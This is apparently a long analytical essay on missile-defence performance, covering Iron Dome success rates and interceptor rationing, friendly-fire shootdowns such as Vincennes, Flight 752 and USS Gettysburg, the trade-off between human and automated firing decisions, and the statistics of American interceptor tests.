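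Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iron Dome's new nemesis* (2024) reproduces a report that a Tamir had destroyed another Skylark near the Lebanese border in 2024, and that senior officers admitted to losing several drones this way. Crews had also fired at migrating cranes. "When there is doubt, we launch," one officer said of the policy. Accepting these losses is reasonable as long as the aircraft has no crew and interceptors are plentiful, but the same policy would be much more dangerous near helicopters.

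Israel's air defences still fire at friendly aircraft and fail to stop hostile ones. Israel National News' *IDF fails to intercept Hezbollah drones over Lebanon* reports that the air force fired interceptors at suspicious objects in at least five incidents over two weeks in autumn 2026. Three of the objects belonged to Hezbollah, one was an Israeli aircraft, and the fifth could not be identified. Only one of the three Hezbollah aircraft was shot down.

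Interceptors can also do harm even when the decision to fire is right. In August 2024, one malfunctioned and crashed into an Israeli patrol boat, killing a sailor, according to the initial military investigation reported by All Israel News. A fuller firing rule would consider that risk as well as the interceptor's price.

### Rockets that got through on 7 October 2023

Hamas began its attack on 7 October 2023 with the heaviest rocket fire Israel had experienced in a single day. An air force investigation summarised by Israel National News counted about 3,700 rockets in the first hours. About 1,000 were aimed at the communities and military positions near Gaza, and Iron Dome intercepted about 500 of those. JNS's *IDF report highlights failure of air-defense system on Oct. 7* instead reports that the defences failed to stop half of all the rockets fired. The air force's version is more specific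 and fits better with how Iron Dome works, since the system would have ignored many of the 3,700. Even the 50 per cent rate near Gaza may understate its performance, because some of those 1,000 may have been heading for open ground.

Only a few batteries were available in southern Israel that morning. A battery with four full launchers has 80 interceptors, so 500 interceptions required at least six full loads, and more if any interceptor missed. The crews had to reload under attack. One officer told The Jerusalem Post that three soldiers from her battalion died in a Hamas ambush while driving to collect more interceptors. Her own battery did not run out.

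The pace also affects how much human control an operator's consent provides. Over four hours, 3,700 rockets average about 15 a minute across the country. An officer taking three to five seconds per rocket could handle 12 to 20 a minute, and several batteries shared the work. But rockets arrive in bursts, and 50 at once would take one officer more than two minutes. The officer near Gaza, "Lieutenant N", described her work that morning as "all automatic in your head". Hawley and his colleagues require conscious problem-solving, so by their standard many such decisions would not count as human control, even though a human made them.

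Rockets can also get through without a saturation attack. In May 2023 a technical fault let a small number through and led to some of the more serious injuries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome tech failure let in Gaza rockets* (2023). The air force said it fixed the fault promptly and reported a 90.5 per cent success rate afterwards, according to Ynetnews' *IDF probe finds, fixes Iron Dome glitch during Gaza barrage*.

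### What the success rate measures

Israeli officials usually quote a success rate of about 90 per cent for Iron Dome, which counts only threatening rockets and not those the system ignores. The IDF's *Clear Skies Ahead* (2017) reports more than 400 interceptions out of more than 800 rockets fired during the eight days of fighting in November 2012, which is about half. But it also reports that crews stopped the vast majority of the rockets threatening populated areas.

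The figures for May 2021 are more complete. Iron Dome shot down 1,428 rockets, 95 per cent of those heading for populated areas, and 60 to 70 hit such areas, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome*. About 1,500 rockets therefore threatened populated areas. The War Zone gives an estimate of 4,300 rockets launched in all, so Iron Dome intercepted about a third of them.

| Period | Rockets in the denominator | Interceptions | Rate |
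| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2012 | 71 heading for populated areas | About 57 | 80% |
| May 2021 | About 1,500 heading for populated areas | 1,428 | 95% |
| May 2021 | About 4,300 launched | 1,428 | 33% |
| 7 October 2023, first hours | About 1,000 aimed at the area near Gaza | About 500 | 50% |

The figures for March 2012 come from *Moment*, which calls the 80 per cent a "claimed" rate. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, also puts the rate closer to 80 per cent in *The Almost Impenetrable Dome*, after deducting the ignored rockets.

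Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had disputed the US Army's claims for Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, thought the true rate was far lower. In 2014 he argued from videos of smoke trails that most interceptors were approaching rockets from the side or from behind. A Tamir interceptor explodes near its target and sprays it with fragments. Postol argued that it had to approach almost head-on to destroy the warhead at the front of the rocket, and that otherwise it might damage the motor but leave the warhead to fall and explode. He estimated that Iron Dome destroyed about 5 per cent of warheads or fewer, and credited sirens and shelters with keeping deaths low. Richard Lloyd, a warhead engineer, made similar criticisms.

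Postol was right that a low death toll does not prove that Iron Dome intercepted many rockets. Uzi Rubin, a former head of Patel's organisation, estimated that the number of rockets fired for each death had already risen from about 100 in 2002 to 2,100 by 2008, before the first Iron Dome battery arrived in 2011. But the smoke trails in the videos are weak evidence too. Defenders of the system reply that a trail ends when the interceptor's motor burns out, so the videos do not show the interceptor's final approach.

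Counting explosions on the ground is a better test, because a warhead that survives an interception still falls to the ground. If Iron Dome had destroyed only 5 per cent of the warheads in May 2021, more than 1,400 should have fallen on or near populated areas in less than two weeks. The reported number was 60 to 70, and Israel could hardly have hidden a difference that large from its own residents.

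Iron Dome's own software produced the estimate of 1,500 threatening rockets, so the success rate could be too high if the software counted harmless rockets as threats. The older observation that about a quarter of rockets land where they can hurt people gives a rough check. A quarter of 4,300 is 1,075, and if 65 of those got through, the defence stopped 94 per cent. This makes a success rate near 5 per cent untenable for 2021, but it doesn't show how well the system worked in 2012, before years of software changes. Patel said in 2023 that the Tamir had stayed the same apart from its algorithms.

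### Rationing in the wars with Iran

Israel mostly uses other systems against Iran's ballistic missiles, so success rates against those missiles don't measure Iron Dome's performance. Arrow 2 and Arrow 3 intercept long-range missiles, Arrow 3 above the atmosphere, and David's Sling covers the ranges between Arrow and Iron Dome. Israel uses Iron Dome mainly against rockets and drones, though Janes, the defence publisher, notes that it has also been used against debris from Arrow interceptions.

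The rule of ignoring harmless weapons also applies to the longer-range systems. In June 2025 Iran launched 574 ballistic missiles. Israel and the United States tried to stop 322 and intercepted 273, or 85 per cent, according to The New York Times' *Israel Facing Prospect of War With a Depleted Missile Defense*. The other 252 included missiles that failed or fell in open areas. Even though many missiles were left alone, American forces used between 20 and 50 per cent of the Pentagon's inventory of THAAD interceptors, which are used for long-range defence. Experts told the newspaper that factories were making only about 24 Arrow 3 interceptors a year.

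The shortage became more visible in March 2026, during a second war. Israel was saving its best interceptors and using upgraded David's Sling missiles against some long-range threats, according to Mint's *Israel is rationing best interceptors—and Iran’s missiles are getting through*. Two Iranian missiles hit the towns of Dimona and Arad after David's Sling failed to stop them.

Software does much of this rationing. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026) reports that the choice between systems is largely automated, under an air force policy that accounts for stockpiles and which batteries are active. The policy in effect sets s, the penalty for having one fewer interceptor, before the missiles arrive. Operators can still override the software. Patel gave the example of an operator adding a David's Sling shot when the software rates Iron Dome as sufficient.

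The Israeli government denied that it was running short of interceptors, although the military acknowledged changing its interception strategy. A senior air force official said David's Sling had stopped the same type of missile before, and put the overall success rate against Iran's missiles at about 92 per cent. At that rate, about 32 of every 400 missiles engaged would get through, so two failures do not prove that rationing was to blame. Rationing has a drawback even when David's Sling succeeds, because the system intercepts missiles at a lower altitude and more debris falls on Israel.

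Officials also said that money was not the main consideration in choosing a system. This is plausible, because a David's Sling interceptor costs about $320,000 and an Arrow 3 about $650,000, and the difference is small compared with the damage a ballistic missile can do to a town. Building another Arrow would also take Israel much longer than finding the extra money.

Tamirs are easier to replace. According to UA.News' *Rafael says Tamir stockpiles grew after wars with Iran*, Rafael's chief executive, Yoav Turgeman, said in autumn 2026 that the company had more of them in stock than before the wars, even though thousands of interceptors had been used. He had a reason to sound reassuring, since he was speaking at an arms exhibition, but Rafael also expects a new plant in Arkansas to make about 1,000 interceptors a year. If he is right, Iron Dome's crews can still launch when in doubt, while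 Arrow crews have to consider what they will need for the next salvo.

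## Shootdowns in which people made the decision: Vincennes, Flight 752, Gettysburg and Kuwait

When an Iron Dome crew launches at an uncertain target, it usually loses at most an interceptor or a small drone. If the target may have people aboard, the usual safeguard is to require a person to approve the shot. People still chose to fire on two airliners, in 1988 and 2020, and on American jets over the Red Sea in 2024. A pilot reportedly also fired on American jets over Kuwait in 2026.

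Some people conclude from such cases that software should decide whether to fire, because people under pressure misread displays and see what they expect to see. Testing this argument from human error means asking what the person who fired knew and whether a rule applied to the same data would have done better.

In the best-documented recent case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets in the early hours of 22 December 2024 as they returned to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. It destroyed one jet, and both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later.

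### A cruiser that had barely sailed with its carrier

Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the carrier strike group, but it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Planners had scheduled ten days of sailing together before the deployment, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut that to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times reports that one strike group official told investigators the crews worked down a list of exercises and never had time to try again when something failed.

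The cruiser reached the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen, and nobody from Gettysburg had helped plan them. Members of the watch in the ship's combat information center did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the jets would return or how the Houthis might respond.

Three systems should have helped the crew recognise the jets: IFF; Link 16, a radio network on which aircraft report their own position and identity; and the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into a shared picture. The investigation, quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, describes intermittent IFF faults. Old replies stayed on the display, encrypted replies did not appear, and the system failed to match replies with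 CEC's tracks. Link 16 had also dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days. Sailors did not properly report these failures up the chain of command.

A Navy officer told reporters the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing deficiencies in Aegis.

That makes some public summaries misleading. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which can be true only if "mechanical" excludes electronics and software, since the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The Navy's press release, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. It mentions no equipment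 fault, so someone who read only the press release would take this for a purely human failure.

### From the first strike to the second missile

The investigation uses Greenwich Mean Time, three hours behind Yemen, so its timeline falls on the evening of 21 December.

| Time (GMT) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches its planned attack on Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is out of action |
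| During the evening | The Houthis answer sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassign strike jets to defend the ships |
| Before 11.25 p.m. | The defending jets head back to the carrier while Gettysburg changes its watch and lands a helicopter |
| 11.25 to 11.26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two jets, and a voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
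| The next few minutes | The carrier's battle watch captain gives no order to stop firing for almost five minutes |

Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment of the strike jets surprised him, and he called his superiors to say it worried him. He therefore knew that more friendly jets than expected were defending the ships. But when the jets came back, some of their radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

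The new watch had less information than the previous one. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. The helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagements, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was also having problems.

The system attaches an aircraft's identity to its radar track, so if the radar loses the aircraft and finds it again, the system may start a new track with no identity. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, thinks something like this happened on the Gettysburg. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he writes that an operator received a valid friendly reply from the first jet before the helicopter landed, and that the radar later picked the jet up again and the crew identified it as an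 incoming missile. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its report and did not name his sources. The report supports his account of the reduced radar coverage, but his claim about the earlier reply is less certain.

The first jet's crew saw the missile leave the ship and assumed that it was chasing a drone. They ejected after it turned towards them. The pilot of the second jet, about a minute behind, considered ejecting but switched on the afterburners instead and watched the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and exploded in the water.

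AP says that the ship stopped this missile shortly before impact, and The Washington Times says that the missile deactivated. Either account could fit what the airmen saw if someone on the ship disabled the missile too late to keep it from flying close by. But what they saw does not show that anyone disabled it, and the jet may have outrun it.

The cruiser also targeted a third friendly jet, but the crew did not fire at it.

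### What a missing reply was worth

Investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The crew did not know that their equipment was broken, so they treated the absence of a friendly reply as meaningful. The report refers to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

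How much a missing IFF reply should count depends on how often friendly jets fail to show one and how many friendly jets are still in the air. Suppose, using invented figures, that 900 friendly jets and 100 missiles approach a ship over some long period, and that missiles never send a friendly reply. If IFF works and misses only 1 per cent of the jets, nine jets and 100 missiles show no reply, so an object with no reply is a missile 92 per cent of the time. If a fault hides the replies of half the jets, 450 jets and 100 missiles show no reply, and the figure falls to 18 per cent.

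Gettysburg's crew also believed that the friendly jets had landed, so the second row of the table reverses the proportions, to 100 jets and 900 missiles.

| What the crew believe about traffic | IFF working | IFF missing half the friendly jets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine friendly jets for every missile | 92% | 18% |
| Nine missiles for every friendly jet | 99.9% | 95% |

If a wrongful shot and a missile hit are equally bad, firing makes sense when the chance that the track is a missile is above 50 per cent. On these figures, a crew would fire in three of the four situations and hold fire only in the top right, where it knows both that IFF is faulty and that jets are still on their way home. A new watch told only about the fault would therefore still have fired, and so would one that knew only about the jets and trusted IFF.

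According to the report, as quoted in The Washington Times, the crew also had "multiple data points" that should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. The example shows why the captain could feel confident without that evidence, but it doesn't excuse the failure to look for it.

### Why nobody stopped the second shot

American strike groups use what the Navy calls command by negation. Eyer explains that a subordinate, such as the air-defence commander, acts on his own judgment while the admiral or the admiral's battle watch captain follows events and can overrule him. The admiral is in effect on the loop, supervising a person instead of a machine.

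At 11.25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had labelled an anti-ship missile. The radio call from the air came soon afterwards. Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but the battle watch captain did not order Gettysburg to break off, hold fire or cease fire. The War Zone reports that people were confused about what the cruiser was shooting at, and that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

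Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. They also said the admiral should have stopped the ship from firing on the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The first conclusion is easier to accept than the second, because people had hours to report the faulty IFF and some time to ask where the returning jets were. Stopping the second shot required realising within about a minute that the first target was friendly, then getting an order through a noisy radio circuit. The published times are accurate only to the minute, so they don't show whether the warning came before or after the second launch. An order after the launch would still have been worth giving, because a crew may be able to disable a missile in flight.

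Eyer describes two more warnings that failed. An operator on Gettysburg recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or often enough. If Eyer is right, several people had correctly identified the aircraft by the time the captain fired, but the captain had not, so requiring his consent could not bring their knowledge into the decision.

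The Navy judged Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that earlier decisions beyond his control had constrained him, and that his team could not help him recover. Business Insider reports that fatigue may have contributed. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk the strike group had accumulated. Hodges left the ship in January 2025, in what Navy officials called regular circumstances, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). The Navy says it has taken "accountability actions" but will not say against whom.

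### Iran Air 655: the right height on the tape

Gettysburg had much more advanced sensors and networks than USS Vincennes had in 1988, as The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out. Vincennes nevertheless had better data about its target.

On 3 July 1988 Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reported that August that an operator had associated the airliner with an IFF code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. Others on the watch then reported that the supposed fighter was descending towards the ship.

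The ship's data tapes show that the airliner was climbing steadily throughout and sending a civilian code. It was at about 12,000 feet when Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, which was long enough for somebody to check the aircraft's height again. But the large displays in front of him did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen, in a crowded room during a gun battle. Fogarty recommended improving the display. He also thought that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, because the crew had intelligence warnings of an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit them.

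Rogers also consulted his superior, who agreed that he could engage if the aircraft ignored warnings. Like the second Patriot battery and the command centre in 2003, the superior had no independent evidence, only the reports from Vincennes. The warnings were also a poor test of whether the aircraft was hostile, because many went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and those on the civilian distress frequency did not address it by its flight number or transponder code. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

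Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used and the time he had. The Gettysburg investigation applied a stricter test, judging the captain's decision against all the information available to him. Rogers would probably have failed that test, because the correct height was available on his own ship. Under any rule that requires human judgment, a commander who acts sensibly on a false report can pass Fogarty's test but fail the later one if he and his crew should have discovered that the report was false.

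### Flight 752: a radar pointing the wrong way

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran for Kyiv on the morning of 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its air defences were on alert for retaliation, but the authorities had not closed the airspace. The crew of a Tor, a mobile short-range missile system, fired two missiles at the Boeing 737, killing all 176 people aboard.

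Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board explained the shootdown of Flight 752 in its 2021 final report. The crew had moved the Tor missile launcher and had not properly realigned it with north, so every direction it showed was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator reported the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Under the procedures, he needed approval to fire, but he launched a missile without it less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and a second about 30 seconds later.

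Misalignment of the Tor's radar rotated the whole picture, changing each track's bearing and course but not its distance, speed or height. The data could still have shown that the target was climbing and was slower than a typical cruise missile. Misalignment therefore explains why the airliner seemed to be in a suspicious place, but does not fully explain why the operator took it for a missile.

A Canadian government forensic team, which also reported in 2021, found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown but blamed its civil and military authorities for the conditions that led to it. The team had no access to the crew or the launcher. The Iranian board had better access, but it belonged to the state whose forces had fired, and it left much of the military side unexplained. Iran's word is therefore the main evidence for the misalignment and the failed message, but not for the fact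 that the airspace was open or that two missiles hit a civilian aircraft on a normal departure.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the second war with Iran, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, reportedly to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. This attribution comes from press reports rather than a published investigation, and it does not establish what the pilot saw, what controllers told him, whether IFF was working or who authorised him to fire.

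If the reports are right, the Kuwait case differs from the other three because a fighter pilot fired. A fighter pilot can sometimes fly closer to an aircraft and compare what he sees with what his instruments show, which nobody in a windowless room on a cruiser can do. If a single pilot shot down all three aircraft, he probably also had at least one chance to reconsider between shots. It is unknown whether he had the time or visibility to use these advantages, so the Kuwait losses are not yet evidence for or against human consent.

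### Four decisions side by side

| Shootdown | Time available | Quality of the data | Expectation of attack | Chance to veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Correct height and civilian code in the system, wrong reports from the crew | A gun battle under way and warnings of an attack | A superior agreed, relying on the ship's own reports |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Less than a minute | Direction badly wrong, by Iran's account; height and speed probably sound | Alert for American retaliation | The message to superiors failed, and the operator fired without approval |
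| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Not public for the first shot; about a minute between shots | Faulty IFF and data links, with other evidence that the jets were friendly | Real missiles and drones that night; crew believed friendly jets had landed | Several people on two ships, but no effective order |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Not established | A war with Iran | Not established |

In all three documented cases, the people who fired were expecting an attack that they had good reason to fear, and they did not look hard enough for a harmless explanation. Lack of time alone doesn't explain these mistakes, and neither does bad data, because the Vincennes crew had good data and several times as long as the Tor crew, and still fired by mistake.

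Giving more people a veto would have helped only if they had separate evidence and could make themselves heard. The superior whom Rogers consulted could be heard but had no separate evidence. If Eyer's account is right, there were people on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown who had separate evidence but could not make themselves heard.

### Would an automatic rule have held fire?

Vincennes is the clearest example of a shootdown that a firing rule could have prevented. Under the invented Aegis doctrine statement given earlier, the system fires only at tracks faster than 250 m/s. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots (195 m/s), so the system would not have fired at it. A rule that exempted climbing aircraft would also have spared it, because the software would have used the measured height instead of a crew member's shouted report.

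This inference assumes that someone had written such a condition in advance. Rogers thought he was facing an F-14, and a rule meant to protect ships from fighters would have to cover aircraft flying at 195 m/s. Exempting every climbing aircraft would also exempt hostile ones that were climbing. If the rule had relied on the crew's label, the system would have fired, because the label was false. The tape therefore shows that the computer measured the height correctly, but not that it would have made the right decision.

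Whether an automated rule would have shot down Flight 752 depends on the rule. One that fired at anything approaching outside a civilian corridor would probably have done so, because the misalignment moved the aircraft out of its corridor on the screen. A minimum speed set for cruise missiles could have spared the airliner, provided the Tor measured speed correctly and nobody had lowered the limit to include slow drones. The surest protection would have been an automatic lock that prevented the crew from firing until the coordination centre approved. Because the message failed, the lock would have stayed on. It would also have stopped the battery from firing in a real attack if communications had failed, which is presumably why many commanders would not want it.

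By Eyer's account, Gettysburg already had a rule of this kind. The ship automatically sends an encrypted IFF query before any missile launch, and its weapon system will not fire at a track that returns a valid friendly reply. He believes that a software fault kept some replies from getting through. If he is right, a fully automatic rule that depended on the same replies would have failed too. A minimum target speed for automatic fire might have saved the jets if they had slowed down enough to land, but the public accounts do not give their speed. A rule could also have blocked automatic fire whenever IFF was faulty, but only if the equipment could detect its own intermittent faults. The people using it had tried for weeks to get those faults fixed, without success.

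The third jet is a small piece of evidence for human judgment. If the system's data on all three jets looked alike, a rule for firing at the first two would have applied to the third as well. Gettysburg's crew held fire, perhaps because the warnings had finally reached them, though the public accounts do not give the reason.

In Kuwait, an IFF check that blocked the launch would have protected the F-15Es if their transponders and the fighter's equipment were both working. Without knowing whether they were, we can't tell if such a check would have prevented the shootdown.

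The argument from human error also has a selection problem. Investigators write long reports about people who fired wrongly, but seldom about those who checked again and waited, like the captain of the Sides. By the investigation's count, Houthi forces tried to engage Navy ships more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg shootdown. The crews defending those ships must have let many friendly aircraft pass, but nobody has published how often a person saved one by refusing to fire. Machines also make mistakes, as Patriot did when it mislabelled aircraft in 2003. A malfunction can even prevent a mistaken shootdown. In February 2024 a German warship mistakenly targeted an American Reaper drone over the Red Sea, and Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

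Requiring both a person and a machine to agree before firing adds little safety over relying on one of them if both fail for the same reason. If Eyer is right, this happened on Gettysburg, where the same missing reply helped persuade the crew that the jet was a missile and meant that the automatic check did not block the shot.

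## What the American flight tests can and cannot show

Investigators did not work out how USS Gettysburg's identification equipment had failed until after the ship had shot down a jet. Testing ought to find such faults first. According to *Global Missile Defense Race*, a dataset from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, the United States is by far the most open country about its missile-defence tests, though even its reports give few details of most of them. The published results mostly show whether the interceptor hit its target. Flight tests do little to check whether the same system would hold fire at a friendly aircraft.

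### From the test bench to the firing range

Most of the public evidence comes from three bodies. The Missile Defense Agency develops most of the systems and runs the tests. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assesses the results independently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the programme for Congress.

Engineers begin with single components. In August 2026, for example, they fired the second-stage motor of the next homeland interceptor in simulated low-orbit conditions, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, they connect the system's real computers to a simulator that supplies artificial sensor data, so the equipment responds to a simulated attack. A fully digital simulation replaces the equipment too and can repeat an engagement thousands of times with small changes.

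A flight test uses a real target in the air. The crew may track it and simulate the shot, or launch an interceptor. Operational tests also involve the people who would use the system in war. The U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test* describes a December 2023 test in which soldiers of the brigade responsible for the homeland interceptors launched one at a test target.

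Live shots are rare. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers the year to September 2025, lists 22 test events, and crews fired interceptors at targets in only three. An Aegis system on Guam hit a medium-range missile, two destroyers fired at ballistic targets in a NATO exercise, and a Patriot unit shot down a manoeuvring stand-in for an aircraft or cruise missile. The homeland system only simulated an intercept, using data from a new radar in Alaska.

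### Counting the hits

The homeland system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each carries a kill vehicle that separates from its booster in space and steers itself into a warhead. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) credits GMD with 12 intercepts in 19 attempts since 1999, but the list underneath shows 11 successful tests. The agency probably counted a 2019 test twice, because two interceptors took part and both hit an object. That would also explain why American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) calls the December 2023 intercept the 13th.

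Counting each test once gives 12 hits in 20. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025) counts 11 in 20. The difference is probably due to a September 2006 test. According to Lewis and Grego's *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (2021), the agency scores that test as a hit, but DOT&E scores it as "no kill" because the kill vehicle struck only a glancing blow.

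| System | Hits | Attempts | Hit rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMD, to December 2023 | 12 | 20 | 60% | 36–81% |
| GMD, with the 2006 test as a miss | 11 | 20 | 55% | 32–77% |
| GMD, operational interceptors only | 7 | 10 | 70% | 35–93% |
| Aegis, to August 2021 | 44 | 55 | 80% | 67–90% |
| THAAD, to August 2021 | 16 | 16 | 100% | 79–100% |

The last column gives the range of true hit rates that are reasonably compatible with each record. GMD would score 12 or more hits in 20 tests about one time in 40 if its true rate were 36 per cent, and 12 or fewer about as rarely if it were 81 per cent. THAAD, the Army's mobile defence against short- to intermediate-range missiles, has hit its target in all 16 attempts in these tests, but a system that misses one time in ten would match that record 19 per cent of the time.

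GMD's average also mixes different equipment. The first ten tests used prototypes and produced five hits. The last four, from 2014 to 2023, were all hits, but four out of four is compatible with a true rate as low as 40 per cent. The newest kill vehicle has succeeded in all three of its tests, but according to CSIS, only eight of the 44 interceptors carried it in 2019. Twenty carried the oldest operational type, which failed to separate from its booster in its most recent intercept test, in July 2013.

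The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) says it takes dozens of tests to know a system's reliability with confidence. For a hit rate near 60 per cent, narrowing the confidence interval to plus or minus ten percentage points takes about 92 tests, 72 more than GMD has had. Those 72 tests would take almost 90 years at the rate since 1999. They would cost $14–22 billion at the American Physical Society's estimate of $200–300 million each, and would use more interceptors than the United States has.

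The agency has struggled to keep even to its existing schedule. In the decade to 2020, only 37 per cent of flight tests took place on time, according to Defense Daily's *GAO* (2020). GAO reports that the agency conducted two planned flight tests in fiscal 2020 and that both failed because of problems with equipment belonging to others. In May 2023 GAO was still reporting that the agency had missed its annual testing goals.

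### How scripted the tests were

GMD's tests have been easier than a real attack would be. In the first successful intercept, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target before the kill vehicle took over. The American Physical Society says that only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and that every successful test took place at a time of day when the target would be well lit. In the one launch that Lewis and Grego mark as a night test, in December 2002, the kill vehicle failed to separate, so the test could not measure how well it detects a target in the dark.

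Some tests had no decoys. In others, the decoys looked clearly different from the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor in advance to look for that difference. GMD has never faced several attacking missiles at once in a flight test. FAS's *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups* quotes a government report that put the tests' operational realism below 50 per cent.

Testers have good reasons to follow a script. If engineers change one thing at a time and the test fails, they know where to look for the cause. Flying missiles over populated areas is also dangerous. But DOT&E complains that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to resemble combat, and the American Physical Society notes an incentive to keep them easy. The agency regards successful tests as a message to adversaries, so a public failure undermines that message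 as well as costing money.

A miss under easy conditions is therefore more informative than a hit. A kill vehicle that can't separate from its booster in a scheduled test probably can't in a war either. A hit on a well-lit target with a known appearance doesn't show how well the interceptor would perform against an unfamiliar one.

This helps explain DOT&E's cautious verdict that GMD "has demonstrated the capability" to defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures when all its sensors support it. The verdict gives no estimate of how often the system would succeed, so it is compatible with any hit rate in the table.

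Combat is less scripted than flight testing, and the regional systems have now seen a lot of it. The Missile Defense Agency dates THAAD's first combat intercept to January 2022, in the United Arab Emirates. The agency's director, Collins (2026), told Congress that American forces had since fired hundreds of THAAD interceptors in Israel's defence and that the network was performing "exactly as intended". DOT&E agrees that THAAD has shown its worth against Iranian and Houthi missiles but still wants tests against more complex raids. NTI, which gathered data on 221 tests and 144 combat engagements from several countries, found that strong test records were accompanied by weaker results in combat. Its dataset is incomplete because militaries publish little about their tests or combat engagements.

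DOT&E has not had access to the U.S. Army's data on how Patriot has performed in Ukraine. Those data could be especially useful because Patriot faces both aircraft and ballistic missiles there.

### Several shots at one missile

The usual answer to a mediocre hit rate is to fire more interceptors. The arithmetic is the same as for layers of defence. With n independent shots, each with a chance p of hitting, the chance that at least one hits is

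1 − (1 − p)^n

The American Physical Society expects GMD to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. Four shots at each of ten missiles would use 40 of the 44 interceptors.

| Hit rate per shot | One shot | Two shots | Four shots | All ten missiles stopped, four shots at each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36% (low end of the interval) | 36% | 59% | 83% | 16% |
| 60% (the test record) | 60% | 84% | 97% | 77% |
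| 81% (high end) | 81% | 96% | 99.9% | 99% |

Even if combat is no harder than the tests, which is a generous assumption, the test record is consistent with a chance of stopping all ten anywhere between 16 and 99 per cent. An official who quotes only the 97 per cent figure for a single missile leaves out most of this uncertainty.

It is also doubtful that interceptors succeed or fail independently of one another. Those of one type share a design, software and often a production line, and they receive the same radar data. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a fault that disables every interceptor, and that otherwise each hits 75 per cent of the time. If the fault were present in one test in five, testers would measure a hit rate of 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. Four independent shots at that rate would stop a missile 97 per cent of the time, but with the shared fault they would stop it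 only about 80 per cent of the time. Firing more interceptors could not raise the figure above 80 per cent, because the fault would disable them too.

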